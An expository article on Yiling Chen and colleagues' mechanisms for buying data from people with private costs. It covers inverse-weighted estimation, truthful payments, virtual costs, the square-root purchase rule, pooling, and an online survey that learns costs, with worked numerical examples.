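# Yiling Chen's mechanisms for buying data for learning and statistical estimation

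## Why a fixed price for data gives a biased sample, and how to correct it

Yiling Chen is a professor of computer science at Harvard University who studies how to keep AI systems reliable when the people they depend on act in their own interest. Between 2015 and 2019, she and her co-authors published three papers on buying data. *Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (Abernethy, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes how to buy records one at a time to train a predictor. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (Chen, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) describes the most accurate survey for a buyer who knows the distribution of prices people want, but not each person's price. *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation* (Chen and Zheng, 2019) covers a buyer who doesn't know that distribution and has to learn the prices while the survey is running.

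People want different amounts for their data, and the amount may depend on what the data contain. The papers study how a buyer with a limited budget should set prices and use the records it buys so that the resulting estimate or predictor is provably accurate. Abernethy and colleagues give the example of a drug company that wants to train a disease classifier on hospital patients' records. Patients who have the disease may demand more money than patients who do not, in which case sick patients will be underrepresented in the records the company can buy cheaply.

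Roth and Schoenebeck posed the survey version of the problem in *Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply* (2012), before any of the three papers appeared. Most of the tools below come from their paper or from the auction theory it drew on. Statisticians had known for decades that people who answer a survey differ from people who refuse, and they usually dealt with this by assuming something about how the two groups differ or by filling in the missing answers. Roth and Schoenebeck treat respondents as sellers, each with a price, and pay them, which lets them avoid assumptions about how the groups differ.

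### What the papers assume

The buyer is an analyst. Each data holder owns one record, z, and has a cost, c, which is the smallest payment they would accept for the record. Only the data holder knows c. In the survey papers, z is a number between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants its average over the population. In the learning paper, z can be any training example, such as a labeled image.

"Cost" means different things in different papers. In *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation*, it is the private cost of revealing one's data. Roth and Schoenebeck list time constraints and privacy concerns among the reasons the cost of answering a survey varies from person to person. Chen and Zheng mean the effort of producing an answer. For example, someone asked how long they exercised in November has to time each workout, add up the times and report the total. The mathematics is the same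 in each case because it depends only on the lowest payment the person will accept.

The cost may depend on the record in any way. People who exercise a lot may own a fitness tracker that times their workouts, which makes it easier for them to report how much they exercise. Heavy drinkers may find it harder than others to keep track of their drinks. The analyst doesn't know the direction or strength of this relationship, so the accuracy guarantees have to hold for every possible one.

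Data holders may lie about their cost, but the model assumes they cannot fake the record itself. This assumption suits medical files better than questionnaires answered from memory. Data holders do not care what the final estimate is, and in the basic model they do not mind what their stated cost might reveal about them. The budget limits average spending over the mechanism's random choices, so a single run may exceed it.

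### One price for everyone

Suppose half the population has z = 0 and a cost of $1, and the other half has z = 1 and a cost of $2.50. The true mean is 0.5. If the analyst offers everyone $2, only the people with a cost of $1 accept. They all have z = 0, so the average of the records is 0. Making ten thousand offers at $2 instead of a hundred would give the same average, but the wrong estimate would seem much more reliable.

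The error disappears once the price reaches $2.50, because then everybody sells. But the analyst now pays $2.50 to people who would have taken $1. In a real population, the price would have to be high enough for even the most reluctant person to sell. Roth and Schoenebeck say they want to avoid paying each respondent a million dollars. At such a high price, a fixed budget buys only a small sample.

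An analyst who can afford $1.20 per person could avoid this bias by picking 48% of the population at random and offering each of them $2.50. The sample is small but unbiased. This crude method is a useful baseline, because a more sophisticated one should do better on the same budget.

### Buying at random and weighting what comes in

A better approach is to buy from every data holder with some probability, but less often from holders with higher costs. Let A(c) be the probability of buying from a holder with cost c. In the example, the analyst could buy from $1 holders with probability 0.8 and from $2.50 holders with probability 0.4.

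Out of 100 people, 50 of each kind, the analyst then expects to buy 40 zeros and 20 ones. The plain average of those 60 records is one third instead of the true 0.5, because people with cheap data are twice as likely to be included. The analyst chose the purchase probabilities and can therefore correct the distortion by weighting each record by the inverse of its probability. A record bought with probability 0.8 counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and one bought with probability 0.4 counts 1/0.4 = 2.5 times. The 40 zeros then represent 50 people, and the 20 ones represent the other 50. The weighted total is 50, and dividing it by all 100 people gives 0.5.

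This is inverse weighting, and the estimate it produces is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which statisticians have used since 1952:

estimate = (1/n) × sum of zᵢ/A(cᵢ) over the records bought,

where n counts everyone approached, and people whose records the analyst did not buy contribute zero. A record enters the sum with probability A and counts 1/A times when it does, so on average it contributes exactly z. That argument makes no use of how costs relate to records, which is why the estimate is unbiased (right on average) under any link between them. The same trick works outside surveys. Abernethy and colleagues use it, under the name importance weighting, to train a learning algorithm on a fraction of the data as if it had received all of it.

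The correction works only if every data holder has some chance of selling, however high their cost, because no weight can make up for a group the analyst never buys from. A very small chance also makes the estimate more variable. If the purchase probability A is 0.01, one purchased record counts a hundred times, so the estimate changes sharply depending on whether that purchase happened. An unbiased estimate can therefore still be far from the truth in any one sample, and the remaining problem is to choose A to keep the variance low.

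### Payments that keep stated costs honest

Costs are private, contrary to what we have assumed so far, so the analyst has to ask people for them. The analyst uses the answers both to set the purchase probability and to compute the weight. Paying people exactly what they state gives them a reason to overstate their costs. Someone whose cost is $1 would gain nothing by telling the truth, because they would receive $1. If they stated $2.50 instead, their chance of selling would halve to 0.4, but they would make a profit of $1.50 on a sale, for an expected gain of 0.4 × $1.50 = $0.60.

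A mechanism is truthful if no data holder can gain by misstating their cost, and individually rational if it never pays a seller less than the cost they stated. Truthfulness puts a limit on A before any question of accuracy arises: the purchase probability must not rise with cost. The proof takes two lines. Let two people have costs c₁ < c₂, purchase probabilities A₁ and A₂, and payments P₁ and P₂. Neither wants to imitate the other, so

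A₁(P₁ − c₁) ≥ A₂(P₂ − c₁) and A₂(P₂ − c₂) ≥ A₁(P₁ − c₂).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves (A₁ − A₂)(c₂ − c₁) ≥ 0, so the person with the higher cost cannot have the higher probability. The converse follows from a lemma that the economist Roger Myerson developed for auctions. For any A that never rises with cost, some set of payments makes the mechanism truthful.

The cheapest such payments have an explicit form. With possible costs c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₘ, a data holder who states cᵢ and sells receives

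P(cᵢ) = cᵢ + (1/A(cᵢ)) × sum over j above i of A(cⱼ)(cⱼ − cⱼ₋₁).

The second term is the extra payment that gives people a reason to report their costs honestly. It adds up what a person could gain by posing as each higher-cost type, and divides by A(cᵢ) because the analyst pays it only when a sale happens. Chen and Zheng report, citing the 2018 paper, that any other truthful and individually rational payments for the same probabilities are at least this high at every cost.

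In the example, no one has a higher cost than the $2.50 holders, so they receive $2.50. The $1 holders receive 1 + (1/0.8) × 0.4 × 1.50 = $1.75. A $1 holder who reports honestly sells with probability 0.8 at a profit of $0.75, for an expected gain of $0.60. One who claims a cost of $2.50 sells with probability 0.4 at a profit of $1.50, which also gives an expected gain of $0.60, so there is no benefit to lying. A $2.50 holder who claimed a cost of $1 would be offered $1.75 and would have to refuse it or lose money.

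Roth and Schoenebeck show that the analyst can get the same result without asking for costs first. The analyst offers each person a random price: $2.50 with probability 0.4, $1 with probability 0.4, and no offer with probability 0.2. People whose cost is $2.50 accept only the higher price, so they sell with probability 0.4. People whose cost is $1 accept either price, so they sell with probability 0.8, at an average price of $1.75. Under mild smoothness conditions, every truthful survey has an equivalent that uses take-it-or-leave-it offers, with the same purchase probabilities and average payments. People can't gain by misstating their costs, because nothing they say changes the price. The analyst must still learn each seller's cost, because the weight given to their data depends on it. Abernethy and colleagues point out that a seller who has already accepted has no reason to lie about this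 cost, but no reason to tell the truth either.

### What a record really costs the analyst

Buying from expensive people raises the bill twice. The analyst pays them, and also has to pay the cheaper people more, because there is now someone worth imitating. Virtual cost puts both amounts into one number. Let f(cᵢ) be the share of the population with cost cᵢ and F(cᵢ₋₁) the share with a lower cost. Then

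virtual cost of cᵢ = cᵢ + (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) × F(cᵢ₋₁)/f(cᵢ).

The virtual cost for the $1 holders is $1, because nobody has a lower cost. For the $2.50 holders, it is 2.50 + 1.50 × 0.5/0.5 = $4. The extra $1.50 is the difference between the two costs, and the analyst owes it once per $2.50 holder because there is one $1 holder for each of them.

Virtual costs are useful because, under the cheapest truthful payments, expected spending equals expected virtual cost. In the example, the expected payment per person is 0.5 × 0.8 × $1.75 + 0.5 × 0.4 × $2.50 = $1.20, and the expected virtual cost is 0.5 × 0.8 × $1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × $4 = $1.20. The analyst can therefore ignore payments while choosing A and act as if buying data at known prices of $1 and $4. For a random sample of 1,000 people from this population, the expected bill is $1,200, with a standard deviation of about $32. A budget that only has to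 hold on average allows overruns, but they are small at this scale.

### The square-root rule

What remains is to choose A so that a given budget yields the most accurate estimate. An inverse-weighted record of size w adds w²/A − w² to the variance of the total, and only w²/A depends on the purchase probability. So the problem is to

minimise the sum of wᵢ²/Aᵢ, subject to the sum of cᵢAᵢ being at most B.

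Abernethy and colleagues solve it with a Lagrangian, the standard device for optimising under a constraint. Attach a multiplier λ to the budget and form

L = sum of wᵢ²/Aᵢ + λ × (sum of cᵢAᵢ − B).

Setting the derivative with respect to each Aᵢ to zero gives −wᵢ²/Aᵢ² + λcᵢ = 0, and therefore

Aᵢ = wᵢ/√(λcᵢ),

or 1 where the formula would exceed 1. The budget then fixes λ. Because w²/A is convex in A, this is the minimum. In economic terms, the last dollar spent on each person cuts the variance by the same amount. Returns diminish as A grows, so a person who costs four times as much sells half as often, where a simple proportional rule would have cut them to a quarter.

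In the formula, w measures how much a record matters. For training a predictor, this is how strongly the record would change the current predictor. A survey analyst does not know z before buying the record, so the cautious choice is to set w to its maximum, 1, for everyone. The survey analyst must also replace c with the virtual cost, because that is what a purchase adds to the bill. Abernethy and colleagues derive the formula for an easier setting, in which the buyer pays sellers only their cost.

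With virtual costs of 1 and 4, the rule gives A = 1/√λ for the cheap half and 1/(2√λ) for the expensive half. Expected spending per person is 0.5 × 1/√λ + 0.5 × 4/(2√λ) = 1.5/√λ. Setting that equal to $1.20 gives √λ = 1.25, which yields the probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. With a budget of $1.50 per person, the cheap half would sell for certain, and any further money would go to the expensive half.

Roth and Schoenebeck had reached this rule for surveys in 2012, for yes-or-no questions and a smooth distribution of costs that the analyst knows in advance. Their purchase probability is √(α × f(c)/(F(c) + c × f(c))), with α set by the budget. The virtual cost here is c + F(c)/f(c), so their formula is a constant divided by the square root of virtual cost. Where the formula would make the purchase probability rise with cost, and so give people a reason to misreport their costs, they use pooling, which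 gives people with different costs the same probability. Rules of the same form also solve the reverse problem of reaching a target accuracy for the least money.

The square-root rule minimises the average of 1/A, which is 1.875 under the rule and 2.083 under the crude lottery that offers $2.50 to 48% of people, a reduction of about a tenth. In the example population, however, the lottery has the lower variance, 0.79/n against 1.00/n, because the 1s belong to the people with high costs, whom the rule approaches less often. If the people with low costs had held the 1s, the rule would have had the lower variance, 0.38/n against 0.79/n. An analyst who does not know how costs and data are related has reason to plan for the least favourable case, and all the survey papers judge a mechanism by that case.

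But 1.875/n is only an upper bound on the variance in that case. Roth and Schoenebeck chose to minimise the bound because it is far easier to handle, and they prove that it exceeds the true worst case by at most 1/n. They call this a very good approximation, which it is when the budget is tight and purchase probabilities are low, since 1/A is then large and the extra 1/n matters little. But with probabilities as high as 0.8 and 0.4, the least favourable link between costs and records gives a variance of about 1.02/n, little more than half the bound. In 2018, Chen and colleagues set out to minimise the worst-case variance itself.

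## The most accurate survey when the distribution of costs is known

*Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* keeps Roth and Schoenebeck's set-up, in which the analyst knows how costs are distributed, perhaps from an earlier survey, but not how they relate to the data. It minimises the worst-case variance exactly, whereas Roth and Schoenebeck minimised an upper bound on it. The resulting purchase probabilities differ from the square-root rule when the budget is large enough to buy data from much of the population.

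The analyst posts a menu of (probability, price) pairs, and each person picks one. In the paper's example, a health agency wants the average weight of a population and can spend $7 per person. Half the people have a cost of $0, a quarter have $4 and a quarter have $8. The agency offers two options: be weighed for certain and receive $7.20, or be weighed with probability 0.8 and receive $8 if weighed. People with a cost of $0 prefer the first option. People with a cost of $4 expect to gain $3.20 either way, and the paper assumes they take the first. People with a cost of $8 can only accept the second, and the agency multiplies their weights by 1/0.8 = 1.25. Average spending is 0.75 × $7.20 + 0.25 × 0.8 × $8 = $7. Any truthful survey can take this form, with at most one menu item for each possible cost.

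### The survey as a game

Virtual costs let the analyst find the best menu by choosing only the purchase probabilities, without also having to choose the prices. The analyst can treat each record as if it had a known price equal to its virtual cost, provided that the purchase probability never rises with cost. Below, vₜ denotes the virtual cost of people with the t-th lowest cost, πₜ their share of the population and Aₜ their purchase probability.

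The next step is to find the least favourable data. Suppose everyone with a certain cost has z = 0.3. Now give 30% of them z = 1 and the rest z = 0. The group's average is still 0.3, but the average of z² rises from 0.09 to 0.3, and the variance of the estimate rises with it. The same change works for any values between 0 and 1, so the worst data contain only 0s and 1s. All that is left to specify is qₜ, the share of 1s among people with the t-th cost. The variance is then

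n × variance = sum of πₜqₜ/Aₜ − (sum of πₜqₜ)².

The second sum is the population mean, which the rest of this section calls m.

The paper treats the design as a zero-sum game. The analyst picks the probabilities A to make this expression small, and an imaginary adversary picks the shares q to make it large. The expression is convex in A and concave in q, which are the standard conditions for such a game to have an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. The analyst's equilibrium choice is the optimal survey, because its variance is highest on the population the adversary picks in equilibrium, and no other survey within the budget has a lower variance on that population.

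If the analyst knew q, the best probabilities would be proportional to √(qₜ/vₜ), with a cap at 1. This is the square-root rule with an extra factor for how many 1s a group holds, since a record of 0 adds nothing to the weighted sum whether or not the analyst buys it. As a group gets more 1s, the expression changes at the rate πₜ(1/Aₜ − 2m). The adversary therefore fills the group with 1s if 1/Aₜ is above 2m, fills it with 0s if 1/Aₜ is below 2m, and is indifferent if they are equal.

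### Why low-cost data holders share one probability

The 2012 bound drops the subtracted term, m². Without it, extra 1s always raise the expression, so the adversary gives everyone a 1, and the analyst's best response is the plain square-root rule.

With the subtracted term, a population made up entirely of 1s may no longer be the worst case. The estimate varies because the analyst misses some people and, if records differ, also because of who is in the sample. When the analyst buys nearly every record from cheap data holders, the adversary does better by giving some of them 0s. The analyst has overspent on that group and should move money to more expensive people. But if the analyst moves too much, the adversary switches the cheap group back to 1s.

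The analyst and the adversary settle at Aₜ = 1/(2m) for the low-cost group, where the adversary is indifferent about that group. Because m is the same for the whole population, all groups about which the adversary is indifferent have the same purchase probability. This is the pooling in the paper's main theorem, where everyone up to some cost threshold sells with the same probability, and the probabilities above it follow the square-root rule. The pooled probabilities are also the analyst's best response only if the adversary assigns 1s within the pool in proportion to virtual cost, so that qₜ/vₜ is constant.

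The paper gives the thresholds in closed form. The plain square-root rule is exactly optimal while the average budget per person is at most

½ × √v₁ × (average of √v),

where v₁ is the lowest virtual cost. At that budget, the cheapest people sell with probability one half. Below it, 1/A is at least 2 for everyone, and since m cannot exceed 1, the adversary has no reason to use any 0s. At the other end, once the budget per person reaches half the highest virtual cost, the pool covers everybody and the best survey is a lottery with equal probabilities. In between, the analyst can find the threshold by binary search over the possible costs. With some cost distributions, the pooled probability reaches 1 before the pool covers everyone, and further money then goes to people with higher costs. The weighing menu is a case of this. There, the plain square-root rule, capped at 1, would give the same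 two options.

### The running example at $1.50 a person

In the previous section's example, equal numbers of people have costs of $1 and $2.50, and their virtual costs are $1 and $4. With $1.50 to spend per person, the square-root rule buys from everyone whose cost is $1 and half of those whose cost is $2.50. The survey's variance is highest when everyone with the $1 cost has a data value of 0 and everyone with the $2.50 cost has a value of 1. In that case, n × variance is 0.5/0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75.

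Equal probabilities of 0.6 also use up the budget. They give a worst case of 0.694, which is already better than the square-root rule.

The optimum lies between the two. The adversary gives 1s to all the $2.50 holders and about 39% of the $1 holders, so m is about 0.697. The $1 holders sell with probability 1/(2 × 0.697), or about 0.717, and the survey spends the rest of its budget buying from the $2.50 holders with probability 0.571. The worst case is 0.665. The payment rule pays $1 holders about $2.19 and $2.50 holders $2.50. Although the pool contains only one group here, pooling has a large effect on that group's probability. Under the square-root rule, $1 holders would sell twice as often as $2.50 holders, but in the optimal survey they sell only about 1.26 times as often.

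The table gives the purchase probabilities for the $1 and $2.50 holders at several budgets, with the worst-case n × variance after each pair.

| Budget per person | Square-root rule | Equal probabilities | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.75 | 0.50, 0.25: 2.00 | 0.30, 0.30: 2.33 | 0.50, 0.25: 2.00 |
| $1.20 | 0.80, 0.40: 1.02 | 0.48, 0.48: 1.08 | 0.65, 0.44: 0.97 |
| $1.50 | 1.00, 0.50: 0.75 | 0.60, 0.60: 0.69 | 0.72, 0.57: 0.67 |
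| $2.00 | 1.00, 0.75: 0.42 | 0.80, 0.80: 0.39 | 0.80, 0.80: 0.39 |

The square-root rule cannot be improved for budgets up to $0.75, and equal probabilities are best from $2. Exact optimisation reduces the variance of the square-root rule by about 5% at $1.20 and 11% at $1.50, so it is worth doing when the budget can buy a large share of the population. An analyst who can afford one record in twenty can use the 2012 rule without losing accuracy.

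For smooth cost distributions whose average virtual cost is at least half the maximum, the paper also gives an approximation that doesn't require solving a game. It caps virtual costs at twice the budget per person and finds the single probability that would spend the whole budget at the capped costs. Everyone below the cap gets that probability. The method then lowers the probabilities above the cap, following the square-root rule, until spending at the uncapped costs fits the budget. It also works well in the running example, even though that has only two costs. With a budget of $1.50 per person, it gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5625 and a worst case of 0.667.

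Whether pooling helps also depends on whom the survey is about. The formula above assumes that the people approached are a random sample from a larger population, whereas Chen and Zheng estimate the average of only the n people approached. Each person then adds z²(1/A − 1) to the variance of the total. This amount never falls as z rises, so the worst population is all 1s and the square-root rule is exactly optimal. At $1.50, the rule gives a worst case of 0.50 for this target, compared with 0.57 for the pooled survey and 0.67 for equal probabilities.

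### Several averages at once, and regression

An analyst may want several averages from the same people, such as the share with diabetes and the share with high blood pressure. The paper measures error by the sum of the variances. If every combination of 0s and 1s can occur, the adversary's best choice is the same for each average, so the total is the variance for a single average multiplied by the number of averages, and the optimal menu does not change. The condition fails for mutually exclusive categories such as age bands, because nobody can have a 1 for two of them.

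The paper's other extension is linear regression. Each person has features x, such as age and height, and an outcome y, such as the severity of a disease, with

y = x·θ + ε.

The analyst wants to estimate the coefficients θ. The residual ε, the part of the outcome that the features do not explain, has mean zero and lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. People mind revealing the outcome but not the features. Their cost may depend on the residual in any way, but must be independent of the features.

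The analyst fits θ by least squares, weighting each purchased record by 1/A. In large samples, the error is the product of a factor that depends only on the features and the average of ε²/A. The purchase probabilities affect only the second factor, so the optimal menu does not depend on the features.

Take U to be at least as far from zero as L. As before, the worst residuals sit at the two extremes. Because they must average to zero, the share of people with residual U is fixed at |L|/(U + |L|), and the adversary can only decide who they are. The most damaging choice is the people whose records the analyst buys least often, which means the people with the highest costs. The analyst therefore expects errors of size |L| from cheap people and U from expensive ones, and the optimal rule has three parts:

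- low costs: A = α|L|/√v, or 1 if that is smaller
- a middle range: one constant probability
- high costs: A = αU/√v, or 1 if that is smaller

The budget fixes α. The middle range pools people with different costs to keep the mechanism truthful. Without pooling, the purchase probability would jump up where the formula switches from |L| to U, and people with costs just below that point would gain by overstating them. In the running example, the two groups have the same purchase probability when U is more than 2.5 times as far from zero as L. If U and L are equally far from zero, all extreme residuals are equally harmful, so it doesn't matter how the adversary assigns them, and the plain square-root rule is optimal.

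The assumption that features and cost are independent is hard to defend for demographic features like those in the paper. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users how much they would accept for sharing their data, with real payments that rewarded honest answers. People who put a lower value on their data were on average younger, poorer and less educated. Without independence, inverse weighting would still move the regression towards the best linear fit for the whole population, but the error would no longer split into two factors, and the proof that the three-part rule is optimal would not apply.

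### How well the assumptions hold

The same experiment bears on the assumption that the analyst knows the cost distribution. Lin and Strulov-Shlain randomised the range of prices people saw. A list from $0 to $50 lowered the stated valuations by 37% to 53% compared with a list from $50 to $100. A cost distribution learned from one survey may therefore not apply to another that shows people different prices, such as those on a menu.

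A mistake about how many people have each cost leaves the estimate unbiased, because people choose from the menu according to their own costs and the weight depends only on the option they choose. If 70% of the population had a cost of $1, instead of half, the menu would cost about $1.53 per person instead of $1.50. Underestimating the highest cost is much worse. If the expensive half wanted $2.60, none of them would accept $2.50, and the survey would miss them completely.

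Some people may refuse to sell their data at any price. About 20% of the Facebook users valued their data above $100, the highest price on offer. The share who gave extreme answers, such as refusing to share at any price, was 15.5% with the high price list and 21.2% with the low one. If a fifth of the population never sells, no menu gives an unbiased estimate, and the error in the mean can be as large as 0.2 however many people the analyst approaches. Liao, Su and colleagues (2021), in *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition*, study a model in which people with high costs may not take part, and the analyst minimises a weighted sum of bias and variance. The optimal rule still uses one probability for low virtual costs and the square-root rule for higher ones.

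The proof also assumes regularity, meaning that virtual cost rises with cost. Chen and Zheng point out that this often fails for a finite group of people. If three people have costs of 1, 10 and 11, their virtual costs are 1, 19 and 13. The square-root rule would then buy more often from the person with cost 11 than from the one with cost 10, who would gain by claiming 11. Clustered costs cause the same problem, because the few people just below a cluster have very high virtual costs. The Facebook users' valuations clustered near the ends of the price range they saw. Chen and Zheng's own mechanism does not require regularity.

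The optimal survey plans for the worst possible link between costs and data, so another rule can be more accurate when the real link is milder. Its variance falls between those of the square-root rule and equal probabilities in both of the following cases. If costs and data were unrelated and half the records were 1s, n × variance at $1.50 would be 0.50 under the square-root rule, 0.54 under the optimal survey and 0.58 with equal probabilities. In the running population, where the 1s all belong to the $2.50 holders, the order is reversed, with 0.58 for equal probabilities, 0.63 for the optimal survey and 0.75 for the square-root rule.

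The restriction to linear unbiased estimators costs the most. "Linear" here means a weighted sum of the records with no constant added, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is the only unbiased estimator of that kind. But suppose the analyst subtracts ½ from every record before weighting it and adds ½ back at the end:

estimate = ½ + (1/n) × sum of (zᵢ − ½)/A(cᵢ) over the records bought.

The estimate is still unbiased after the shift. Every shifted record is within ½ of zero, so the worst-case n × variance is a quarter of the average of 1/A. The square-root rule minimises that average exactly, with no pooling except at the cap of 1. At $1.50, the worst-case n × variance is 0.375, compared with 0.665 for the best survey without the shift.

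Roth and Schoenebeck made an equivalent observation in passing in 2012, that coding the answers as 1 and −1 gives an estimator whose variance matches their bound. They also cite a proof that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than Horvitz-Thompson for every possible population. If every record is 0, for example, Horvitz-Thompson returns exactly 0, while the shifted estimate still varies. But the shifted estimator has a better worst case at every budget in the table, and the improvement is largest when the budget is small. At $0.75 a person, it lowers the worst case from 2.00 to 0.75.

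## Buying data without knowing people's costs in advance

The optimal survey requires a known cost distribution, and an analyst who underestimates the highest cost misses part of the population. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* suggests in a footnote that an analyst who doesn't know the distribution could spend part of the budget learning it, but does not work out how. Chen and Zheng describe a survey that lets the analyst learn the costs while buying the data. The analyst knows the number of people, n, and an upper limit on costs, C. People arrive one at a time in random order, and the analyst must finish dealing with each person before meeting the next.

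### Putting virtual costs back in order

The square-root rule requires virtual costs that rise with cost. The costs of 1, 10 and 11 from the previous section break this condition because their virtual costs are 1, 19 and 13. The analyst does best by giving the people with costs of 10 and 11 the same purchase probability. Only their combined virtual cost of 32 then matters, so the analyst replaces both 19 and 13 with their average, 16.

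For a longer list, the analyst averages the virtual costs over every stretch that starts at a given person and continues through people with higher costs, then assigns that person the lowest of these averages. If the result is lower than the value assigned to someone with a lower cost, the analyst raises it to match. Chen and Zheng call the resulting values regularized virtual costs. Myerson's auction theory has a similar step, called ironing.

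The square-root rule then works as before. With averaged virtual costs of 1, 16 and 16, the purchase probabilities are λ, λ/4 and λ/4, and expected spending is λ × (1 + 19/4 + 13/4) = 9λ. A total budget of 4.5 gives λ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125. The lowest prices that keep reports truthful are 3.50 for the first person and 11 for each of the others, which again gives expected spending of 4.5.

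### The survey round by round

When the i-th person arrives, the analyst has heard i − 1 stated costs and proceeds as follows:

1. Add C to the stated costs and treat the resulting list of i costs as if it were the whole population.
2. Work out the square-root rule for that list, using averaged virtual costs and the budget planned for this round.
3. Ask the new arrival for their cost, and apply the probability and price of the nearest listed cost that is at least as high.
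4. If the purchase goes through, weight the record by 1/A. Either way, add the stated cost to the list.

Because C is always on the list, even a person with a higher cost than anyone before them has some chance of selling, and the estimate stays unbiased. Each person appears only once, and the cost they state changes the list only for people who come later, so nobody can gain by misstating their cost.

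The budget for each round is the less obvious part. Let bᵢ be the planned spending per person in round i, so that the analyst works out the rule for i people with i × bᵢ dollars. Now take a benchmark analyst who knows every cost and has the whole budget B for everyone. Buying from any i of the people at the benchmark's probabilities would cost at most B. With i × bᵢ dollars, the online analyst can afford those probabilities multiplied by i × bᵢ/B, which raises 1/A, and with it the variance that a record adds, by a factor of B/(i × bᵢ). Leaving out constants, the best schedule solves the problem

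minimise the sum of B/(i × bᵢ), subject to the sum of bᵢ being at most B.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives bᵢ proportional to 1/√i, so the analyst spends more at the start, when the list is short and represents the population poorly.

In the full mechanism, round i gets √n/(4√i) times the average budget per person, where n is the number of people. With 10,000 people, the first round gets 25 times the average, the 625th gets the average, and the last gets a quarter of it.

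In the running example, half of the 10,000 people have a cost of $1 and half have a cost of $2.50, the budget is $1.50 per person, and the limit C is $5. The plan allows $37.50 for the first arrival, far more than the analyst can use, since nobody's cost exceeds $5. Each of the first 56 people is certain to sell, at $5. By the end, the list describes the population almost perfectly, but only about $0.38 per person is available. The last people with a cost of $1 sell with a probability of about 0.25, and the last with a cost of $2.50 sell with a probability of about 0.12. An analyst who knew the costs from the start would use probabilities of 1 and 0.5 throughout.

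### How much accuracy the analyst loses

Chen and Zheng prove that the worst-case variance is at most

16 × (benchmark variance + 1/n + 1/(n√n × A*(C))),

apart from a factor that approaches 1 as n grows. The benchmark is the optimal survey for an analyst who knows every cost, with one imaginary person of cost C added to the population. A*(C) is the probability with which the benchmark buys from that person.

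The 16 is the product of four factors of two. Two come from the uneven schedule and two from not knowing the next person's cost. One new cost can double or halve the averaged virtual costs of the others, and the analyst has to allow for this once in the spending and once in the accuracy.

In the example, the worst-case n × variance is about 3.1, roughly six times the 0.50 when the analyst knows the costs. Most of the gap comes from unspent money. The planned budgets add up to at most half of B, because the proof allows for each person costing twice as much as planned. That doesn't happen here, so the analyst spends only about $7,200 of the $15,000.

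The theorem's upper bound on n × variance would be about 50, which is a poor prediction of the actual error. The benchmark accounts for only 8.5 of this, and the two extra terms account for the rest. Chen and Zheng expect these terms to be small in non-trivial problems, and the 1/n term is small when the budget is tight. The last term depends on how far C lies above the highest real cost, so setting C very high to be safe weakens the guarantee. They report no experiments, and it is not known whether the constant of 16 can be improved.

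The estimate is unbiased in any order, but the budget and variance guarantees both rely on people arriving at random, so that early arrivals resemble later ones. In a real survey, the people who find it easiest to answer may well answer first. If all 5,000 of the $1 holders came first, the analyst would treat the first $2.50 holder as having a cost of $5, buy their record with a probability of about 0.4%, and count it 274 times if the purchase went through.

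Chen and Zheng point out that people have less incentive to be honest about their costs when their answers cannot affect what they receive. This is a drawback of the simpler plan of asking some people only for their costs, buying nothing from them, and then running the known-cost survey on everyone else. That plan also requires estimating virtual costs from a sample, which is hard because they depend on how many people have almost exactly a given cost. Chen and Zheng's own mechanism does not eliminate the incentive problem, since the first 56 people in the example get $5 whatever they say.

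In an auction, the buyer doesn't need to know the cost distribution either, because competing bids set the price. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) describes a second-price auction for units of information. Sellers do best by stating their true costs if the buyer can observe the quality of their data, but the auction is no longer truthful if quality is private. Auctions are also a problem for surveys because they favour the cheapest sellers, which brings back the bias that inverse weighting is supposed to remove.

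### Confidence intervals, and leaving out the most expensive people

Chen and Zheng build an interval that contains the true mean with a probability of, say, 95%. It is centered on the weighted estimate and extends a multiple of the estimated standard error on each side. A biased estimate may give the shortest such interval, because a few people whose data is very expensive can account for much of the variance.

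Suppose 99% of people have a cost of $1, 1% have a cost of $100, and the analyst has $0.50 per person. The virtual cost of the $100 group is $9,901. Under the square-root rule, people in that group have about a 0.25% chance of selling their data, and everyone else has about a 25% chance. If the analyst buys nothing from the $100 group, everyone else's chance rises to about 51%. The price they are paid also falls from about $2 to $1, because they can no longer gain by claiming a cost of $100.

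Ignored records count as zero, so ignoring them can only lower the estimate, by at most the share of people ignored. Adding that share, here 0.01, to the upper end of the interval accounts for this bias. With 10,000 people and a margin of three standard errors on each side, ignoring records shortens the worst-case interval from about 0.157 to 0.069. The standard error shrinks as the survey grows but the bias does not, so with a million people the interval is about equally long whether or not the analyst ignores records.

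Under the best rule, the analyst ignores everyone whose averaged virtual cost is above a threshold and applies the square-root rule to everyone below it. People exactly at the threshold may face a lottery. Chen and Zheng prove this for a simplified objective, the sum of the squares of the two parts of the interval's length, and show that the simplification lengthens the interval by at most a factor of two.

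The online version follows the same rounds with a quarter of the planned budget. The expected length of its interval is at most 8√10, or about 25, times that of a benchmark computed with the costs known, plus terms that shrink in proportion to 1/√n. This guarantee is weak because a mean between 0 and 1 lies in an interval of length 1 before the analyst buys any data, so the bound is informative only if the benchmark's interval is shorter than about 0.04. The interval in the example has length 0.069, so the bound is uninformative there.

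### What a stated cost reveals

Chen and Zheng assume that people do not mind what their stated cost reveals about them. This assumption is the mechanism's most serious weakness, because the problem it addresses is that costs may depend on the data. A patient who asks a high price for a medical record hints at an illness, even if the analyst doesn't buy the record and the patient is paid nothing.

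Learning makes the hint more informative, since the analyst sees both the cost and the record of everyone who sells. Suppose again that all the $1 holders have a record of 0 and all the $2.50 holders a record of 1. After a few dozen purchases, the analyst could guess each new person's record from their stated cost. Offering a menu of prices instead of asking for costs doesn't help, because the option a person picks reveals much the same information.

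Chen and Zheng acknowledge that people who care about privacy may hesitate to report their costs, and that this makes a truthful online mechanism harder to design. They also ask whether the analyst could improve the estimate by predicting the records of people who did not sell, although people who care about privacy worry about this kind of inference.

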